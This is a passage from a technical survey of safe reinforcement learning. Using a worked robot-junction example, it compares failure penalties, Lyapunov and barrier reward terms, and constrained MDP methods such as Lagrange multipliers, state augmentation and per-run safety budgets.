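The 2024 version no longer makes the claim. It places the Minmax penalty between a lower and an upper bound, and includes a theorem that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do so efficiently for all large problems. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) instead sets the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest state values the agent has estimated so far. This rule has no settings to tune and worked well in the paper's simulated control tasks, but it is not a safe substitute for the threshold. At the junction, accurate values lie between 0 (when the run is over) and 7.2, so the rule gives a penalty of at most 7.2. The robot would keep taking the shortcut, because stopping it requires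 a penalty above 22.

### When every action carries some risk

Suppose the road is also slightly dangerous, and the robot falls on it one time in a hundred. The road is now worth 4.95 − 0.01p, and a penalty above 25 makes it better than the shortcut. If the robot must take one of the two routes, no penalty can reduce falls below one in a hundred. If it can also stay where it is for a reward of 0, a penalty above 495 makes staying the best choice, and the robot never falls but never delivers anything. With a penalty between 25 and 495, the robot takes the road and still falls one time in a hundred.

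Discounting also causes a problem because it reduces the penalty for a late failure more than for an early one. Suppose one action leads to immediate failure with probability 0.1, and another leads to failure 100 steps later with probability 0.2. With γ = 0.99 and a penalty of p, their expected discounted penalties are 0.1p and about 0.073p. If no other option has a lower expected discounted penalty, raising p pushes the agent towards the second action, even though it is twice as likely to end in failure.

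Massiani and colleagues expect their theorem to extend to disturbances if the kernel contains only states from which some policy can avoid failure whatever the disturbance. If no such state exists, they recommend limiting risk instead, but a penalty alone cannot generally enforce that limit.

Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension of their lemma to random environments. The designer chooses a limit d on the probability of ever failing, and the agent should avoid every action after which even the best behaviour cannot keep the risk below d. They assume that each such action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. The resulting penalty exists only if qγ^H is greater than d. q can exceed d when there is a gap between the acceptable and unacceptable risks, although the paper says it never can, which would rule out every penalty. At the original junction, the road carries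 no risk and the shortcut carries 10%, so a suitable penalty exists for a limit of 1%. A task with a continuous range of risks has no such gap, so the argument fails.

### Agents that keep some randomness

An entropy bonus also weakens the guarantee. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues showed in *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) that no finite penalty reproduces the constrained solution exactly when there is such a bonus, because the optimal policy gives every action some probability. At the original junction, with a bonus of weight 1, a penalty of 50 reduces the probability of taking the shortcut to 5.7%, and the robot falls in about 0.6% of runs. A penalty of 100 reduces falls to about one run in 24,000, but no finite penalty eliminates them.

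The paper proves that in deterministic environments with finitely many states and actions, a large enough penalty brings the policy as close as the designer likes to the constrained solution. Once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the policy and the constrained solution have the same most probable action in each state. A designer can therefore train with the bonus and then let the agent take only its most probable action.

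The bonus can also keep the agent further from failure. Near a failure, fewer actions are safe, so a safe agent has less room to vary its behaviour and collects a smaller bonus. In a simulated grid with a cliff, a larger bonus moved the agent's most probable path further from the edge, although it also made the path to the target longer. The experiments also suggest that such paths hold up better when noise disturbs the agent's actions. The penalty alone provides no such margin, because an optimal policy may run along the boundary of the kernel.

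### What the designer has to know

Computing p* exactly requires V_min and the rewards on either side of the kernel's boundary. To find these, a designer needs the kernel, and computing the kernel requires a model of the dynamics. People often use reinforcement learning because they have no such model. Finding V_min also requires solving the constrained task that the penalty was supposed to replace.

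Defenders of penalties can reply that the designer doesn't need to know the exact threshold, because any larger penalty also works. The formula from Thomas and colleagues depends only on the discount factor, H, and the range of the rewards, which the designer controls. Designers can often bound H by physical reasoning. For a car that must avoid a collision, the bound is roughly the time the car needs to stop. In their experiments with simulated robots that had to run or hop without falling over or hitting their heads, Thomas and colleagues used a horizon of 10 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, which makes the factor 1/γ^H only about 1.1. The case for a penalty is strongest for systems that fail this quickly.

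They also show how an agent could plan safely with a learned model when the dynamics are unknown. The model predicts a set of possible next states for each action, and the agent plans for the worst state in the set. If the set always contains the true next state, the agent acts safely wherever some action has a worst-case value of at least r_min/(1 − γ). Far from its data, the model has to predict large sets, so there may be no such action. They found planning for the worst case too cautious, so the algorithm they tested averages over several models instead, and this guarantee does not cover it.

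Some models have no upper bound on the time to failure. A pole that starts almost exactly upright can take arbitrarily long to fall, and the same is true at the edge of the kernel in many models with smooth dynamics. Massiani and colleagues argue that such models are unrealistic at the edge. For instance, a common pendulum model of walking implies that a walker that is bound to fall can take infinitely many steps first. Calculations with the same and similar models suggest that any walker that can avoid falling can stop within two steps. This argument is reasonable for legged robots, but a designer has to make it again for each system.

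Assuming a much longer time to failure than necessary, as a cautious designer might, leaves the optimal policy unchanged but may make learning much harder. In the example with rewards between 0 and 1, assuming 1,000 steps where 100 would do makes the penalty about 13,000 times larger. Massiani and colleagues warn that an arbitrarily large penalty can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems, and recommend the smallest penalty that is large enough. When Thomas and colleagues raised C in their experiments, the agent violated safety less often during training but took longer to learn the task.

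## The case for building Lyapunov and barrier functions into the reward

A failure penalty gives an agent no signal until it fails, and the learning algorithm then has to work out which earlier decision caused the failure, possibly hundreds of steps back. Control engineers use two kinds of function that can give the agent feedback at every step when built into the reward. A control Lyapunov function measures the system's distance from a target, and some available action can always reduce that distance. A control barrier function defines a set of states, and some available action can always keep the system inside it. For some rewards built from these functions, the optimal policy has been proven stable.

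### Two functions that turn the future into a single step

Westenbroek, Castañeda and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, consider deterministic systems, in which the current state x and the control input u fix the next state x′. A control Lyapunov function W is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and from every state other than the target some input makes it smaller:

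min over u of W(x′) − W(x) < 0

A control Lyapunov function W is defined for a system before anyone has chosen a controller, unlike an ordinary Lyapunov function, which is defined for a system with a particular controller. Any controller that lowers W at every step brings the system to its target, so an engineer can establish stability without simulating the system far into the future.

Most of this section uses a one-dimensional system as its example. The next state is x′ = 2x + u, where u is the input, and the target is x = 0. Without input, x doubles at every step. W = x² is a control Lyapunov function for this system because any input between −x and −3x reduces x², and u = −2x brings the state to zero in one step.

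A control barrier function h is about staying in a safe set. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, give two conditions for deterministic systems. In every unsafe state, h must be negative. Wherever h is zero or more, some input must give

h(x′) ≥ (1 − α)h(x)

for a fixed α between 0 and 1. The value of h may fall, but only by a fraction α per step, so it never drops below zero. A controller that always picks such an input keeps the system in the set where h ≥ 0 forever, which means that this set lies inside the viability kernel.

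For a car approaching a wall, the distance to the wall minus the braking distance is a barrier function, h. The distance to the wall alone is not, because it is still positive when the car can no longer stop in time. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, the braking distance is 25 metres. If the wall is 30 metres away, h is 5 metres, and full braking keeps it there until the car stops.

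### An optimal controller can be unstable

Control engineers usually minimise a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed. A common choice penalises both distance from the target and control effort, which in the example gives x² + u² per step. Without discounting, the optimal controller must bring x to zero to keep the total cost finite, but with discounting the total can stay finite even while the state grows forever.

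Suppose a system evolves as x⁺ = 2x + u, with a cost of x² + u² at each step and a discount factor of 0.2. If the controller does nothing, x doubles and the cost quadruples at every step, but discounting divides it by five. Each step therefore contributes 0.8 times as much as the one before, and the total is 5x². Stopping the system at once with u = −2x costs x² + 4x², which is also 5x². Letting x grow without bound therefore has the same discounted cost as bringing it to zero.

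The optimal controller lies between these two. Its total cost has the form Px², and the formulas in de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, reduce here to

P = 1 + 4γP/(1 + γP)  and  x′ = 2x/(1 + γP)

The state shrinks only if γP is above 1. Setting γP = 1 in the equation for P gives γ = 1/3, so the optimal controller is unstable at any discount factor below one third. At γ = 0.2, P is √5, or about 2.24, and x grows by a factor of 1.38 at every step, or about 25-fold in ten steps. Holding x steady would give a cost of 2.5x², so letting the state grow reduces the cost by about a tenth.

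Westenbroek and colleagues give a general condition that rules this out. Write J(x) for the lowest total discounted cost from x. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives the change in J over one step of the optimal controller:

J(x′) − J(x) = [(1 − γ)J(x) − cost of this step]/γ

J therefore falls whenever the present step accounts for more than a share 1 − γ of the total, and if J falls at every step, it is itself a Lyapunov function. Suppose J is never more than C times the charge for the present state. The optimal controller is then stable if

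γ > 1 − 1/C

A system that is hard to bring under control has a large C and needs a discount factor close to 1. Westenbroek and colleagues describe this as essentially a special case of a result in *Stabilization with discounted optimal control* (Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues, 2016). For general nonlinear systems, *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues, 2017) first proves that a suitable discount factor brings the state close to the target, then adds assumptions to prove full stability.

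The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example, where C equals P, it holds only for discount factors above 0.75, but the controller is stable for any discount factor above 1/3. De Brusse and colleagues derived a less conservative condition for linear systems, which gives exactly 1/3 here.

The paper also describes a two-dimensional system that is stable without control but becomes unstable when the controller looks only slightly ahead. At a discount factor of zero, the optimal controller leaves the system alone. At discount factors between 0.02 and 0.12, it makes the system unstable, and above 0.12 the system is stable again. An earlier condition from the literature certifies stability for this system only from 0.97 upwards, while the new condition does so from 0.30.

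The same problem arises in continuous time. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) shows that for linear systems with quadratic costs, the continuous-time Bellman equation has at most one solution that gives a stable controller, and that this solution exists only if discounting is slow enough. A learning algorithm that solves the equation exactly may therefore still produce an unstable controller.

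Engineers can avoid this by setting the discount factor close to 1. But Westenbroek and colleagues point out that problems with large discount factors often need vast amounts of data, which a physical robot can't easily supply. They therefore looked for a cost function that gives stable controllers at small discount factors.

### What the Lyapunov term changes

Their method adds the change in the Lyapunov function, W(x′) − W(x), to the cost of each step. This looks almost the same as potential-based shaping, but the discount factor is missing from the first term. The difference becomes clear when the added term is split in two:

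W(x′) − W(x) = [γW(x′) − W(x)] + (1 − γ)W(x′)

The part in square brackets is a potential-based term, with −W as the potential when costs are converted to rewards. Such terms leave the optimal policy unchanged. Although x² has no upper limit, in the example γᴺW(x_N) still shrinks to zero for every controller with a finite total cost, so the cancellation works. Any change in behaviour must therefore come from the remainder, (1 − γ)W(x′), which adds a penalty for the size of the next state.

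With W = x² and a discount factor of 0.2, the optimal controller multiplies x by about 0.81 at each step, so the system is stable. If the designer adds only the potential-based part, the multiplier stays at 1.38.

At this discount factor, the remainder adds 0.8x′² to the current cost, which is equivalent to adding 4x′² one step later, when the system is in state x′. This in effect raises the state cost from x² to 5x², and an ordinary cost of 5x² + u² gives exactly the same controller. As the discount factor approaches 1, the remainder vanishes, and Westenbroek and colleagues note that at a discount factor of exactly 1 the old and new costs have the same optimal policies.

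Small differences in how designers write the term therefore matter. Kushwaha and Biron present Lyapunov reward shaping in the purely potential-based form and list possible distortion of the optimal policy as one of its drawbacks. But that form cannot distort the optimal policy, and for the same reason it cannot have the stabilising effect.

Even with the remainder, a true control Lyapunov function does not always guarantee stability. Half of x² is as valid a control Lyapunov function as x², but at a discount factor of 0.2 it gives a controller that leaves x the same size forever, and any smaller multiple lets x grow. Westenbroek and colleagues show that the optimal controller is stable at any discount factor if, from every state, some input lowers W by at least the ordinary cost of that step. In the example, W must be at least 4.24x² to meet this condition. With W = 5x², even an agent with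 a discount factor of zero, which looks only one step ahead, cuts x to a third of its size at each step.

Under the same condition, the stability guarantee also covers policies that are further from optimal. For the ordinary cost, their theorem guarantees stability for policies whose optimality gap is below (1/(1 − γ) − C) times the state's charge. In the example, with a discount factor of 0.8, this allows a gap of about 0.94x². With the Lyapunov term and a large enough W, the allowed gap is at least 5x². This comparison somewhat overstates the new cost's advantage, because a large W also widens the gaps between policies.

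In experiments, the method greatly reduced the data robots needed. Westenbroek and colleagues took a four-legged robot with a poorly tuned controller, designed W from a highly simplified model of its body, and trained a correction with a discount factor of zero. With five minutes of data from the real robot, it tracked a commanded speed much more accurately. In a simulation of the task, the method needed about 2,000 steps to reach an accuracy that took about 24,000 steps with a standard cost.

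They also trained a cart to swing up a pole and balance it. Designing W by hand is difficult for this task, so they used the value function the agent had learned in simulation as W. The policy from simulation failed on the real cart. After one ten-second run with the new cost, the policy managed the swing-up, and after a second run it did so reliably.

The theorem does not cover any of these results, because W was only a guess based on an imperfect model. Westenbroek and colleagues say that the method helps only if the guess is reasonable. In their simulations of a pendulum with a weak motor, for example, the motor could not always lower W, and the agent needed a moderate discount factor to plan several steps ahead.

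### A proof that holds at every discount factor

*CLF-RL* (2025) uses control Lyapunov functions to train walking robots. Usually many inputs would lower W from a given state, and the method leaves the agent free to choose among them by putting the requirement into the reward instead of enforcing it. Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the optimal policy for such a reward is exponentially stable, meaning that the distance to the target shrinks at least as fast as a constant times a fixed factor per step. With the weight on W set to 1, the cost of a step is

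W(x) + ρ × max(0, W(x′) − (1 − λ)W(x))

The reward at each step is −W, with a further penalty of weight ρ whenever W falls by less than a fraction λ. The proof assumes that W lies between two positive multiples of the squared distance to the target, and that some controller, not necessarily the optimal one, always lowers W by at least the fraction λ.

Following that controller gives an upper limit on the lowest total cost J. The controller never incurs the penalty, and after k steps W is at most (1 − λ)ᵏ times its starting value. Adding up the discounted costs gives

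J(x) ≤ W(x)/(1 − γ(1 − λ))

Now consider the optimal policy. Its cost at the present step is at least W(x), because the penalty is never negative, and by the inequality above W(x) is at least (1 − γ(1 − λ))J(x). The Bellman equation says that J(x) is the cost of the present step plus γJ(x′). Subtracting the cost of the present step leaves

γJ(x′) ≤ J(x) − (1 − γ(1 − λ))J(x) = γ(1 − λ)J(x)

Dividing by γ removes the discount factor:

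J(x′) ≤ (1 − λ)J(x)

J falls by at least the fraction λ at every step for any nonzero discount factor, however small. J is at least W and at most a fixed multiple of W, so the distance to the target also shrinks exponentially.

The argument requires only that the penalty is never negative and that the comparison controller never incurs it. The proof therefore still holds with ρ = 0, when the reward is −W(x). The guarantee comes from subtracting the Lyapunov function W(x) in the reward, not from penalising steps that fail to reduce it.

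The discount factor does not matter here because the cost function does not penalize effort. Reducing W adds nothing to the current cost and lowers the cost from the next step onward. In the earlier condition, C is at most 1/(1 − γ(1 − λ)), which is always less than 1/(1 − γ). In the one-dimensional example with a cost of x² alone, the optimal input is u = −2x for any positive discount factor.

If the designer adds a penalty of u² for effort, the total penalty becomes x² + u² again, and the optimal controller is unstable when the discount factor is below 1/3. This reward also contains a true control Lyapunov function, so including one does not by itself guarantee stability.

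In practice, roboticists do penalize effort. Olkin and colleagues therefore prove another theorem for the reward they use in training, which adds exp(−W/σ²) instead of subtracting W, caps the penalty, and subtracts a term for control effort. This theorem has an extra condition, which a small discount factor can violate, partly because the exponential is nearly flat far from the target, where the agent gains little by getting closer. If λ is 0.1 and effort is not penalized, the condition requires a discount factor above about 0.945 to cover the states where W is at most σ², and above about 0.995 to cover those where W is at most 3σ².

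The penalty for failing to reduce W may be more useful here than the theorems imply. In the example with a cost of x² + u², a discount factor of 0.2 and λ = 0.1, adding the penalty with weight ρ = 1 makes the optimal controller multiply x by 0.95 at each step, which is just enough to avoid the penalty. With ρ = 0.4, x grows by about 5% a step. The penalty can therefore stabilise the system, but only if ρ is large enough, and the theorems do not give the required value.

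### What the stability proof assumes

The proof requires W to be a control Lyapunov function for the real system, but engineers usually derive W from a model. If the real robot is heavier than the modeled one or has weaker motors, there may be states from which no input lowers W by the required fraction. The upper limit on J then fails, and so does the rest of the proof, which depends on that limit.

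The policy must also be exactly optimal. Olkin and colleagues analyse the reward as an optimal control problem and leave several features of actual training for future work, including the neural network policy and the random actions the agent takes while learning. However, they extend the result to controllers whose inputs always stay within a fixed distance of the optimal ones. Such a controller brings the state near the target, but not necessarily all the way to it. A small optimality gap does not by itself show that a policy's inputs stay that close to the optimal ones.

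Finally, the result is local, so the robot must start within a certain region around the target. It also concerns convergence to a single point, whereas a walking robot repeats a cycle and its state jumps each time a foot hits the ground. The theorem therefore does not yet cover walking, although a Unitree G1 humanoid that Olkin and colleagues trained with this reward did settle into a steady walk. They also tested a much simpler system, a mass that the agent pushes to a fixed point, and a trained policy stayed within the theoretical limit from all 2,000 sampled starting states.

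Stability alone does not guarantee a safe path, so the designer also needs to know how far the system can stray on its way to the target. The proof shows that J falls at every step, but W may rise for a while. Together, the inequalities imply that W never exceeds 1/(1 − γ(1 − λ)) times its starting value, which is about nine times for a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.1. To conclude that the robot avoids failure, the designer must check that every state with W up to about nine times its starting value is safe, whereas a barrier function addresses failure directly.

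### A value function can serve as a barrier function

Designing a barrier function by hand is difficult for a complicated robot, because it requires knowing which states the robot can still avoid failure from. Tan and colleagues showed that an agent can learn a barrier function from a simple reward. The agent receives 1 for every step that ends in a safe state. Entering an unsafe state gives 0 and ends the run.

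From a state inside the viability kernel, the optimal policy collects 1 at every step forever, so the value is 1/(1 − γ). Suppose, as in the penalty theorems, that failure always comes within H steps from any state outside the kernel. The value there is then at most

(1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ)

which is lower. No state has a value between these two numbers, so any threshold R in the gap separates the kernel from everything else. Tan and colleagues prove that h = V − R, where V is the optimal value function, is a control barrier function for every such R. It is negative in all unsafe states. In the kernel it is zero or more, and some action leads to another state in the kernel, where h has the same value.

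With a discount factor of 0.99 and a limit of 50 steps, R must be above 39.5 and at most 100. The gap narrows as the delay before failure grows:

| Longest time to failure (H) | R must be above | R can be at most | Error in V must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 9.6 | 100 | 45 |
| 50 steps | 39.5 | 100 | 30 |
| 200 steps | 86.6 | 100 | 6.7 |
| 500 steps | 99.3 | 100 | 0.3 |

The last column comes from another theorem in the same paper, which covers approximate value functions. A learned V still gives a barrier function if its error in every state is less than half the width of the gap and the designer keeps R at least the largest error away from both ends. As with penalties, late failures make this harder. V can have a fairly large error if the system fails quickly, but it must be accurate to within about a third of one percent of its maximum if the system takes 500 steps to fail.

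The designer doesn't need a model of the dynamics, but does need some idea of H, the maximum number of steps before failure. Tan and colleagues used a threshold of 50 in their experiments, which is valid by their formula if failure always comes within 68 steps.

The error limit has to hold in every state, including those the agent rarely visits, and the usual measures of training success do not show whether it does. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, an agent with an ordinary neural network achieved an average return of 493 out of 500, but both barrier conditions held in only 48% of the states that Tan and colleagues sampled. Restricting the network's output to the possible range of values and training it directly on examples of unsafe states raised the figure to nearly 100%. Even then, using the learned function to override unsafe actions did not prevent every failure. Tan and colleagues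 describe their check as statistical evidence, not proof, and note that an agent that starts without knowledge of the dynamics will probably fail many times while it learns.

The reward in this theorem also doesn't include the task, so an agent can maximise it by staying safe, without delivering anything or going anywhere. Once the designer adds a reward for the task, the values no longer split into two groups with a known gap between them, so the proof no longer applies.

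### Why a barrier term needs the right weight

Many designers add an existing barrier function to the task reward with some weight η. Whether the optimal policy is then safe depends on η. At the junction from the first section, let h be 1 in every safe state and −1 at the bottom of the fall, and add η times h at the end of the run. The road is now worth 5 + η. The shortcut is worth 7.2 + 0.9η − 0.1η, or 7.2 + 0.8η, so the road is better only if η is above 11. With η = 10, the robot still takes the shortcut and falls one time in ten, even though the reward contains a correct barrier function.

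The barrier conditions ensure only that a safe action exists. They don't ensure that it has a higher value than the unsafe actions, and an optimal policy picks the action with the highest value. In the junction example, the barrier term amounts to a failure penalty of 2η, so the threshold of 11 for η is equivalent to the earlier penalty threshold of 22.

Rewarding the change in the barrier function, h(x′) − h(x), is weaker still in long runs. By the same algebra as for W, this term is the sum of a potential-based part, which has no effect on the optimal policy, and a remainder of (1 − γ)h(x′). At a discount factor of 0.99, only a hundredth of h(x′) can influence the optimal policy.

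Some barrier functions used in optimisation grow without limit towards the edge of the safe set, so in principle any positive weight gives reaching the edge an infinite penalty. But learning algorithms can't work with infinite rewards, and once the designer caps the barrier term, an agent can gain enough reward elsewhere to make crossing the edge worthwhile. An agent that moves in discrete steps can also cross the edge without landing close to it. Kushwaha and Biron discuss a proof by Marvi and Kiumarsi (2021) that adding a weighted barrier function to the cost function preserves safety and optimality. The proof assumes that the barrier function stays finite and that the weight is suitable, so the designer still has to find such a weight.

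Kushwaha and Biron conclude that shaping a reward with a barrier function gives only "soft" safety. Unless something else enforces the constraint, the agent can still violate it, particularly early in training or in conditions unlike those it trained in. If the barrier term has too little weight, it fails to prevent violations, and if it has too much, the policy becomes overcautious. In the studies they reviewed, shaped rewards were associated with violation rates of 1% to 10% on a few common simulated tasks, compared with rates at or near zero for methods that correct unsafe actions before the agent carries them out. They offer these figures as guidance only, because the studies used different constraints and measures. They recommend shaping the reward during training, where it can speed up learning, and using a filter to enforce the constraint when the agent acts.

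## The case for stating safety as a separate constraint

The right weight for a failure penalty or barrier term depends on the task's rewards and the chance of failure, as well as on how much risk the owner will accept. At the junction, the threshold penalty of 22 rises to 44 if the owner doubles the rewards for both routes, or to 52 if the shortcut turns out to cause a fall one time in twenty instead of one in ten.

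A constrained MDP keeps the task reward unchanged and adds a separate limit, for example that the robot may fall in at most 5% of runs. The limit means the same thing even if the rewards change or a shortcut proves more dangerous than expected. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári (2020) calls it almost a tautology that problems are usually easiest to specify with several objectives. One of his examples is a self-driving car that must balance safety, efficiency and comfort.

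### Visit frequencies and the linear programme

A constrained MDP can have several costs, each with its own limit. Eitan Altman's 1999 textbook on the subject sets out a standard way to solve such problems. Instead of searching for a policy directly, the method works out how often the agent should take each action in each state, with later visits discounted:

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γP(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ²P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …]

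The expected return is the sum of x(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ. Expected costs have the same form, so the objective and the limits are both linear in x. The frequencies must also fit the dynamics, because an agent can be in a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there:

sum over a of x(s, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ × sum over s′, a′ of x(s′, a′)P(s | s′, a′)

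Here μ(s) is the probability that a run starts in s. Any non-negative numbers that satisfy these equations are the visit frequencies of some policy. That policy chooses action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s. The problem is therefore a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently.

The robot makes only one decision, at the junction, so x is the probability of each route. The robot must maximise 5x_road + 7.2x_shortcut, where the two probabilities add up to 1 and 0.1x_shortcut is at most 0.05. The best policy takes the shortcut half the time. It earns 6.1 on average, and the robot falls in exactly 5% of runs.

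A deterministic policy, which never chooses at random, can't match this. Always taking the road earns 5, and always taking the shortcut breaks the limit. Szepesvári shows that ruling out randomness can reduce the reward by as much as the difference between the best and the worst policy. An optimal policy needs to randomise in at most as many states as there are constraints, but even that may be hard to accept in a product such as a self-driving car, where a random choice makes it difficult to explain what happened. Ruling out randomness also makes the problem much harder to solve. Even checking whether a deterministic policy can meet all the limits is NP-hard, because a suitable choice of limits turns the question into whether a route exists that visits every point of a network exactly once.

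In an ordinary MDP, at least one policy is optimal wherever a run starts, but with a constraint there may be no such policy. Suppose that half of the robot's runs never reach the junction and carry no risk. Because the 5% limit applies to the average over all runs, these safe runs allow the robot to take the shortcut, with its 10% risk, every time it reaches the junction.

### Why no fixed weight picks out the best policy

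An obvious way to turn a constrained problem back into an ordinary one is to charge for each unit of cost at a fixed rate. This rate is the Lagrange multiplier, written λ in this section. At the junction, the objective becomes

5x_road + 7.2x_shortcut − λ(0.1x_shortcut − 0.05)

Apart from a constant, this is the same as a failure penalty of λ. The best policy always takes the shortcut if λ is below 22 and always takes the road if λ is above 22. At exactly 22, the routes are worth the same, so every policy is optimal, including one that always takes the shortcut and falls twice as often as the limit allows. No value of λ makes the policy that takes the shortcut half the time uniquely optimal.

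This is consistent with strong duality, a theorem that holds for constrained MDPs. For any λ, the maximum of the objective above is at least the best return within the limit, because a policy that meets the limit loses nothing from the last term. By strong duality, the lowest of these upper bounds equals the best return within the limit. At the junction, the bound is 7.2 − 0.05λ when λ is below 22 and 5 + 0.05λ when it is above. Its lowest value is 6.1, at λ = 22, which matches the best return within the limit.

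The right multiplier therefore gives the right value, but it doesn't determine the policy. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) point out that the best constrained policies are always among those that are optimal for the right multiplier. But policies that violate the limit may be optimal for it too, and the reward doesn't lead a learning algorithm to favor the ones that meet the limit.

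Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the mistake of solving the problem with the right multiplier alone, and compares it to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who chooses at random, every strategy breaks even on average, including always playing rock. But an opponent who can respond will beat a player who always plays rock, so only random play is safe. In a constrained MDP, the multiplier is like the opponent. A policy that always takes the shortcut is optimal at λ = 22, but it would do badly if λ could rise in response to the falls.

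The same thing happens in a deterministic environment. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, a controller chooses between a safe action and a rewarding one that leads to certain failure at the next step. The discount factor is 0.1 and the discounted risk must not exceed 0.01, so the best policy chooses the failing action with probability 0.1. This policy is optimal only with a penalty of 10, and at that penalty every other policy is optimal too. The weighted reward does not include the risk limit, and the same penalty corresponds to many different limits, just as the multiplier at the junction is 22 for limits of 1%, 5% and 9%. With a limit of zero, by contrast, any penalty above the threshold in Massiani and colleagues' theorem makes every optimal policy safe.

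Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that maximising the expected sum of a single reward can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. Szepesvári finds this limiting for problems with constraints on expected returns, because adding the rewards together is not enough to solve them.

### Multipliers that change while the agent acts

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that has to monitor two regions. From a central area, it can move to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the centre. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible in the centre. One solution is for the robot to choose between its two options by tossing a coin at every step, so that it spends a third of its time in each place.

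Suppose a designer gives time in the centre a weight of 1 and looks for suitable weights for the two regions. If both weights are below 1, the robot spends half its time in the centre and can't meet both requirements. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the robot stays in the region with that weight for ever. If both are exactly 1, all policies earn the same reward.

A robot with a memory doesn't need to choose its moves at random. It can spend one step in the centre, two in the first region, one in the centre and two in the second region, then repeat. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose making the multipliers part of the state, which automatically gives the agent a suitable memory.

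During training, the agent learns what to do for every combination of state and multipliers, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. When the trained agent acts, the multipliers keep changing. After each short period, the multiplier for a requirement rises if the agent fell short of it and falls if the agent did more than it had to, but it never drops below zero. For the junction, with one run per period, the rule is

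new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (falls in this run − 0.05))

The multiplier thus tracks how far the agent is behind on its requirements. In the monitoring problem, the agent switches between policies that each neglect some region, but in the long run it still spends the required third of its time in each of the two.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, with this method, the long-run average over the agent's actual trajectory meets every constraint with probability 1. The expected long-run reward is at most the step size times B²/2 below the best possible, where B is the largest amount by which a constrained reward can differ from its requirement in one step. The proof assumes that some policy meets every constraint with room to spare, that the rewards are bounded, and that the agent's experience in each period is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run averages. The last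 assumption is often false, because what happens in a short period may depend heavily on where it began. They also prove a version that replaces this assumption with long enough periods and a further technical condition. The agent must also have learned an optimal policy for every value of the multipliers it encounters.

All of this can hold at the junction, but it may take a very large number of runs. If λ starts at zero and the step size is 1, the robot takes the shortcut on every run until λ reaches 22. On average, this takes more than 400 runs, and the robot falls more than 40 times, about twice as often as the limit allows. After that, λ stays close to 22 and the robot falls in about 5% of runs, but it never makes up for the roughly 20 extra falls at the start. Reducing the step size to 0.1 raises the guaranteed average reward from 5.65 to 6.05 but causes about ten times as many extra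 falls. Starting λ at 22 would avoid the extra falls, but the designer would have to know the risk of the shortcut in advance.

In a simulation with four regions to monitor, all 100 of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' test runs met the requirements, though each lasted 200,000 steps. An average limit suits systems in which brief violations do little harm. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) applies the method to up to 1,000 electricity users who share a grid and can tolerate momentary spikes. The users must exchange values with their neighbours to agree on a common multiplier. When the researchers switched this exchange off, the users stayed within the grid's capacity only by postponing their demand indefinitely, so a policy can satisfy a constraint while failing at the task.

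### Limits on the average and limits on every run

A limit on expected safety cost does little to bound the cost of the worst runs. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained agents to balance a double pendulum with a limit on the average safety cost. The agents learned to prioritize the task from some starting positions and safety from others. They met the limit on average, but their costs varied widely between runs, and some runs looked like those of an agent trained with no limit.

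Sootla and colleagues propose a limit that must hold in every run. The agent starts each run with a safety budget, each unsafe event uses up part of it, and the remaining budget becomes part of the state. The designer then makes the task cost infinite once the budget drops below zero. Any policy that might exceed the budget has an infinite expected cost, so a policy with a finite expected cost stays within the budget with probability 1. The best such policy is also optimal for the problem with the limit. The modified problem is an ordinary MDP, so the designer can apply a standard learning algorithm to it unchanged.

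The difference is easiest to see if the robot has to get past the junction 20 times in a run, and somebody puts it back on its wheels after each fall. The owner will accept one fall per run, either on average or as a budget:

| Policy | Expected reward | Expected falls | Chance of two or more falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the road | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Toss a coin at every crossing | 122 | 1 | 26% |
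| Take the shortcut until the first fall, then the road | 119.3 | 0.88 | 0% |
| Always take the shortcut | 144 | 2 | 61% |

The coin toss gives the highest possible reward with an average of one fall, but in about a quarter of runs the robot falls at least twice. The third policy gives the highest possible reward if the robot must never fall twice, and earns only about 2% less. It works because the robot remembers whether it has fallen. If the robot can't remember this, it must always take the road to be certain of staying within the budget.

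How much reward is lost by guaranteeing no falls depends on the problem. In the original junction example, each run has only one crossing, so a limit of zero falls rules out the shortcut completely and reduces the reward from 6.1 to 5.

In practice, Sootla and colleagues replace the infinite cost with a large finite number. They prove that the optimal values approach the right ones as this number grows, but with any finite number the method is again a penalty, and an optimal policy may accept a small risk of overspending. On the double pendulum, raising the number to 100 led to fewer runs with high safety costs, but raising it to 10,000 or more led to more of them again, which they attribute to numerical difficulties.

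On a simpler pendulum task, policies from five training runs were tested 100 times each, with no violations. A true violation rate of up to about 0.6% is consistent with this result, so it doesn't show safety with probability 1. A few runs broke the limit on more complex tasks. The method also doesn't prevent violations during training, and each additional constraint adds a variable to the state.

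### An average of policies or the last one

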